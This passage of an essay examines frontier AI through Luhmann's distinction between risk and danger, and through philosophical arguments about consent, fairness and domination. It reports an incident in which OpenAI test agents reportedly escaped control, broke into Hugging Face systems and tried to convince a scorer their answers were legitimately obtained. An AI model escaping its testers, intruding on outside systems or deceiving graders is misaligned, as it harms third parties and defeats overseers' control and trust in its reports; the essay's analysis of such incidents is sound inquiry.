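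California attributes the harm to OpenAI, which its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack foreseeable, given "OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also objects that everyone who relies on a connected computer has to pay for protection against such experiments. The state still has to prove its case. If it does, OpenAI could have to pay penalties and give up profits, so more of the harm would fall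 on the company that made the decision.

Luhmann's distinction also covers unforeseen harms, so intention matters less to it than it may to a court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A commentator in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* pointed out that hacking is an offence only if someone does it knowingly.

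### Can an AI agent be a decision-maker?

Luhmann died before the question of whether software could decide to break into a company arose, but his theory allows software to count as a decision-maker. He treated decisions as attributions and counted organisations as decision-makers although they have no minds. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the agents were conscious. They were decision-makers for anyone who attributed the attack to their choices, as METR did when it looked for their reasons. Bonta instead attributes the attack to OpenAI's decisions and treats it as a foreseeable result of them.

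It is less clear that an agent can take a risk, because it has so little to lose. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents were trying to convince the scorer that they had obtained their answers legitimately. An observer could say that the agents risked failing the test, but they had no customers, money or reputation at stake. If they decided anything, their decisions mainly endangered other people.

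Whether the agents count as decision-makers doesn't affect Hugging Face's position, since the harm came from outside the company either way, but it does affect OpenAI's. If observers attribute the attack to the agents and regard them as separate from OpenAI, the damage to OpenAI's own systems looks like a danger, and OpenAI looks like another victim. If they attribute the attack to the decision to run the test, the damage is a risk that OpenAI took.

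Observers can also make both attributions at once. When a bank clerk steals from customers, people blame the clerk for the theft and the bank for its poor controls. The customers can sue both, and a court can send the clerk to prison. An AI agent, by contrast, has no money to pay damages, and a court cannot hold it accountable. California's complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

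## Does imposing a danger without consent make a decision illegitimate?

Someone can agree that OpenAI's test endangered Hugging Face's customers and still think that OpenAI had the right to run it. Legitimacy in this normative sense, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, is a moral and political matter. Several writers argue that frontier developers have no such right when their decisions endanger everyone, mainly because they never asked the public. In steps, the argument is:

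1. A few frontier developers make decisions that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Most people take no part in these decisions and cannot opt out of the consequences, so for them the catastrophe is a danger.
3. Nobody may impose a grave danger on other people unless they consent or someone entitled to act for them authorises it.
4. The public has not consented, and nobody entitled to act for it has authorised the decisions.
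5. The decisions therefore lack legitimacy.

Only the second step is Luhmann's, since it relies on his definition of danger. The first combines a forecast with a fact about the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that a small number of firms build frontier systems, but treats this as a reason to think the law can keep track of them. The third step is a moral rule, which Luhmann's theory does not supply because it is descriptive. The fourth is a claim about politics.

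### Who makes the argument

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a family in a taxi. A bridge is starting to rise for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The potential benefits were far greater than five minutes saved, but everyone on Earth could die, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be endangering. OpenAI released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but that does not show Altman was entitled to take the chance, since the taxi would also clear the gap 99 times out of 100.

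Häggström argues that AI developers need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would take elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and a well-informed electorate. He doesn't require the individual informed consent that doctors need before they operate, because applying that rule to a project that affects billions would give each person a veto and halt technological progress. Under any weaker rule, however, a project could go ahead without the consent of some of the people it affects. He thinks developers need collective consent even if no catastrophe occurs, because their plans would disrupt every part of the labour market. He also puts the current risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages, and he would presumably still object to that risk if a majority had voted for it.

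Truthdig's 2026 essay *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* is angrier and relies more on consent. The essayist calls it tyranny for companies to build, "without the permission or consent of the people", something that their own leaders say might kill everyone. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, and the essayist complains that this never happened. The essayist also thinks the public would probably vote to end the project, but the surveys cited cover attitudes to AI and do not show how people would vote on a ban. If a majority voted for superintelligence, the essay's main complaint would be much weaker, while Häggström's objection to the size of the risk would still apply.

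Others have made the same complaint. Daily Maverick quotes a podcast remark that six people are "determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, reports that prominent researchers consider it an impermissible imposition to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

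Neither Häggström nor the Truthdig essayist cites Luhmann. Paaßen and colleagues do, but their conclusion is about trust. The sociologist Volker Schmidt, who works with the kind of systems theory Luhmann developed, published an article on AI in *Risk Sciences* in 2025. The publisher's summary, KeAi's *Taming AI with morals?* (2025), mentions neither consent nor the distinction between risk and danger. Schmidt doubts that governments or ethics can contain the risks of advanced AI, because laws may be out of date by the time they take effect, and moral norms vary between traditions and lack reliable enforcement. Schmidt also warns that moralising may inflame conflicts. These are reasons to doubt that a moral rule about consent would restrain developers, but a rule can be correct even if it can't be enforced.

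### A right not to be exposed to risk

People endanger one another without consent all the time, which makes it hard to defend the premise that doing so makes a decision illegitimate. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, meaning a right that other considerations can override. If nothing could override it, the right would forbid driving, since every motorist slightly raises a stranger's chance of being killed. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same result, because anyone could veto another person's car or coal fire, leading to what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

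The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a problem with the idea that the right lapses when the probability of harm is low enough. People who believe in such rights think that stealing even a penny violates them. Since they set no minimum size for a harm, they have no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Häggström also finds it difficult to set a threshold. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but will not condemn a decision on it alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

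Hansson tests several rules for when a risk is acceptable. If a risk were acceptable whenever the total benefits outweighed it, a polluting factory could endanger its neighbours as long as people elsewhere gained enough. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, nobody could drive, because a stranger's journey is of no use to me. But I benefit from a system in which we may all drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when I live near a factory whose products you use and you live near one whose products I use.

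Under such a system, one class of workers might still bear nearly all the danger and be only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Driving passes this test fairly well, but frontier AI is harder to judge. A farmer in Malawi may benefit from medicines AI helps discover, but will never train a frontier model, and most of the profits go elsewhere. Developers could share the gains more widely. Even then, people would receive their share only if they survived, so it is unclear what share would be fair in return for a serious chance of extinction.

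Hansson's rule also changes the argument, because it does not require consent. A developer could satisfy it without asking anyone, or violate it even with majority approval. A critic of AI development who adopts the rule has to show that the development is unfair to the people it endangers, and the lack of a vote is at most part of the evidence.

### What people could reasonably agree to

Contractualists judge an action by whether it follows principles that everyone could reasonably accept. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Risks and impositions*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon considers a principle that allows risky projects if those in charge take a certain level of care. Someone injured despite the precautions has a reason to reject this principle, but people who benefit from such projects have a reason to reject a stricter one.

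Another contractualist, Rahul Kumar, argues that a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian even if the driver doesn't hit them. The pedestrian is entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within limits that the pedestrian could reasonably agree to. A similar complaint against an AI developer would not depend on whether a catastrophe happened.

Setting the limits is difficult. Hansson objects that people who imagine themselves choosing principles together would not all use the same rule for decisions under uncertainty. A cautious person might refuse any chance of extinction, while someone else might accept a small one in return for large gains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the criteria for accepting risk as unsolved and names affected members of the public among those who should work on them.

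### Freedom from domination

A third possible basis for the premise is a theory of freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, draws on the Roman idea that slaves are unfree because they depend on a master's will, however much the master lets them do. On this republican view, people can lack freedom because somebody could interfere with them, even if nobody does.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) applies the idea to self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. In 2018 some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in a "beta test". Companies had moved their tests there from states such as California because Arizona had laxer rules. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the companies dominated the residents by imposing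 risks at will and with impunity, while the residents had no control over how the companies used this power. On their view, the residents had grounds for complaint even if no car ever hit them.

This republican view comes closer than Hansson's rule to the complaint about AI, because it concerns who has power over whom. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the same theory. On its definition, people are at "ethical risk" if they depend on someone who makes decisions about an AI system and who could wrong or harm them by failing to meet ethical responsibilities. Luhmann would call the possible harm a danger, but he would not have defined it in terms of anyone's responsibilities.

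Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that their account might also condemn playing frisbee in a park, which puts strangers at slight risk without their consent. They reply that domination is a reason against imposing a risk, but other reasons can outweigh it. A developer could therefore argue that the benefits of AI outweigh the domination. Elsewhere they propose adding to Hansson's criterion a requirement that the exposure involve no domination at all, which would rule out the frisbee game too.

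Domination also comes in degrees. A company that a court can fine or a regulator can stop does not act with complete impunity. So the domination argument is weaker against a developer under effective public control, even if its models are as dangerous as those of a developer without such control.

### The developers are in danger too

The leaders of an AI company would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so one might conclude that they impose nothing on others that they do not accept for themselves.

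Suppose that 5,000 people decide to build a system with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Everyone, including the decision-makers, faces the same 1% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, of which only 50 are among the decision-makers, so more than 99.9999% of the expected deaths fall on people who did not decide. The 80 million is an average rather than a forecast, because either nobody dies or everyone does. As Hansson points out, such averages are a reliable guide for road accidents because road accidents are so frequent, but no number of other decisions could balance out a catastrophe on this scale.

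The developers' exposure gives them a reason to be careful, and perhaps gives others a reason to believe they are sincere, but it does not give them authority over everybody else. Häggström's taxi driver would die in the crash too, and he still had to ask for consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm similarly argue that when two drunk drivers endanger each other equally, each still exercises power over the other's life.

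Even when people are equally exposed to a risk, some can also have more reason than others to accept it. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides, since one person can have several of these roles. The founder of an AI company has all three and may become very rich, while a child in another country is exposed and may or may not benefit, but has no say in the decision.

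### Restraint also has victims

If developers slow down, some patients may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Those patients had no part in the decision to slow down either, so the possible loss is a danger to them in Luhmann's sense. He would have agreed that neither slowing down nor continuing is safe.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried its own 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

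This objection shows that a consent rule does not automatically favour restraint. If every patient who might lose a cure had a veto over a pause, and everyone who feared extinction had a veto over development, no decision would be acceptable. One can still argue for restraint on the ground that a government can reverse a pause but nobody can reverse extinction, although the death of a patient during the pause is also irreversible.

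Somebody therefore has to weigh the losses, and the question is whose Faust parameter should count. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Developers know more about their models than most people, but as Rost explains, the philosopher David Estlund considers it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they have the right to be in charge. For example, a surgeon may know which operation a patient needs but still has to ask for the patient's consent.

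### People use AI, and governments allow it

The hundreds of millions of people who have chosen to use chatbots may have consented to that use, but they have not thereby agreed to the training of the chatbots' successors, and they cannot consent for people who have never used one. *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025) describes how people supposedly agree to uses of their voice or writing by clicking through terms of service. According to *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, users of AI that can change how it works cannot know what they are agreeing to, which makes informed consent to some kinds of AI impossible. It adds, however, that people seem able to give informed consent in other situations where they are just as ignorant.

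A harder objection to answer is that elected governments allow companies to develop frontier AI. Citizens authorise legislatures to decide on their behalf, and a legislature that could ban something and does not has arguably permitted it. Few technologies have been put to a public vote, so Häggström's standard would make most of modern industry illegitimate unless he can explain why AI needs a stricter standard than other technologies. The best explanation is the size of the possible loss. Voters may reasonably leave lift safety to officials and still expect a say in whether to risk everyone's life.

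A government can also permit a danger without consulting the people most affected. Arizona allowed the tests in Chandler, but nothing required the state or the companies to consult residents. With frontier AI, the people left out include those in other countries. American voters can replace a Congress that allows a dangerous model, but a voter in Kenya cannot. If American law fully controlled the developers, Kenyans would depend on the American government instead of the companies.

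So the argument's fourth step is more plausible for people outside the countries where the developers work than for citizens of those countries, whose elected governments have the power to intervene.

### Legitimacy through procedure

In *Legitimation durch Verfahren* ("Legitimation through Procedure", 1969), Luhmann defined legitimacy sociologically, as a general readiness to accept decisions, within certain limits, before knowing what they will be. He argued that trials, elections and legislative procedures can produce this readiness without convincing anyone that the result is right.

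Suppose a woman sues her neighbour over a fence, and neither knows who will win. By hiring a lawyer, presenting evidence and addressing the judge as a judge, she treats the court as entitled to decide. If she loses, she may remain angry, but other people will see any further complaints as her own problem. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a higher standard. As Rost explains, he thought that legitimate law must come from genuine discussion among free and equal citizens.

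People who object to a training run have no comparable hearing at which their objection could be considered and rejected. On Luhmann's account, this gives them less reason to drop the matter and others less reason to regard it as settled. A good procedure might change that, but a bad one might too if people happened to accept it.

No procedure can make everyone a decision-maker. Suppose every adult in the world voted on whether to build superintelligence, and 60% said yes. The vote may authorise the decision, but a catastrophe would still be a danger to everyone who voted no, as a meltdown is to a resident who voted against the reactor, and to children, who could not vote. If imposing a danger were enough to make a decision illegitimate, no majority could legitimately approve a dam or a power station.

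### What recent proposals would change

Some proposals would leave the decision with the developers. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This might make a catastrophe less likely, but an agreement among developers would not give the public a say. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) instead asks each organisation to state publicly who can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, and which named person or body answers for going ahead. The proposal is modelled on rocket launches, where one "no-go" is enough to hold the rocket. These public statements would make it easier to attribute a harm to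 somebody's decision, but people outside the organisation still could not stop the training or deployment.

The US government has begun to take part in decisions about releasing AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Officials answerable to an elected president now have some power to block releases, which weakens the claim that nobody has authorised these releases. A check before release can still come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging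 Face during a test.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further by having Congress decide what companies may build. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in November 2026. Americans would be represented in that decision through Congress. People in other countries might be safer because of the ban, but they would have no vote on it or on any later decision to lift it.

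The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, comes closest to the argument from missing consent in its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Rost reports more than 133,000 signatories. A critic in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* doubts that signatures will achieve much, because the major companies carried on after an earlier open letter with more than 30,000. The statement also does not define public buy-in. A favourable opinion poll would be easy to obtain in some countries but would not be binding, and a worldwide referendum would need an institution that does not exist.
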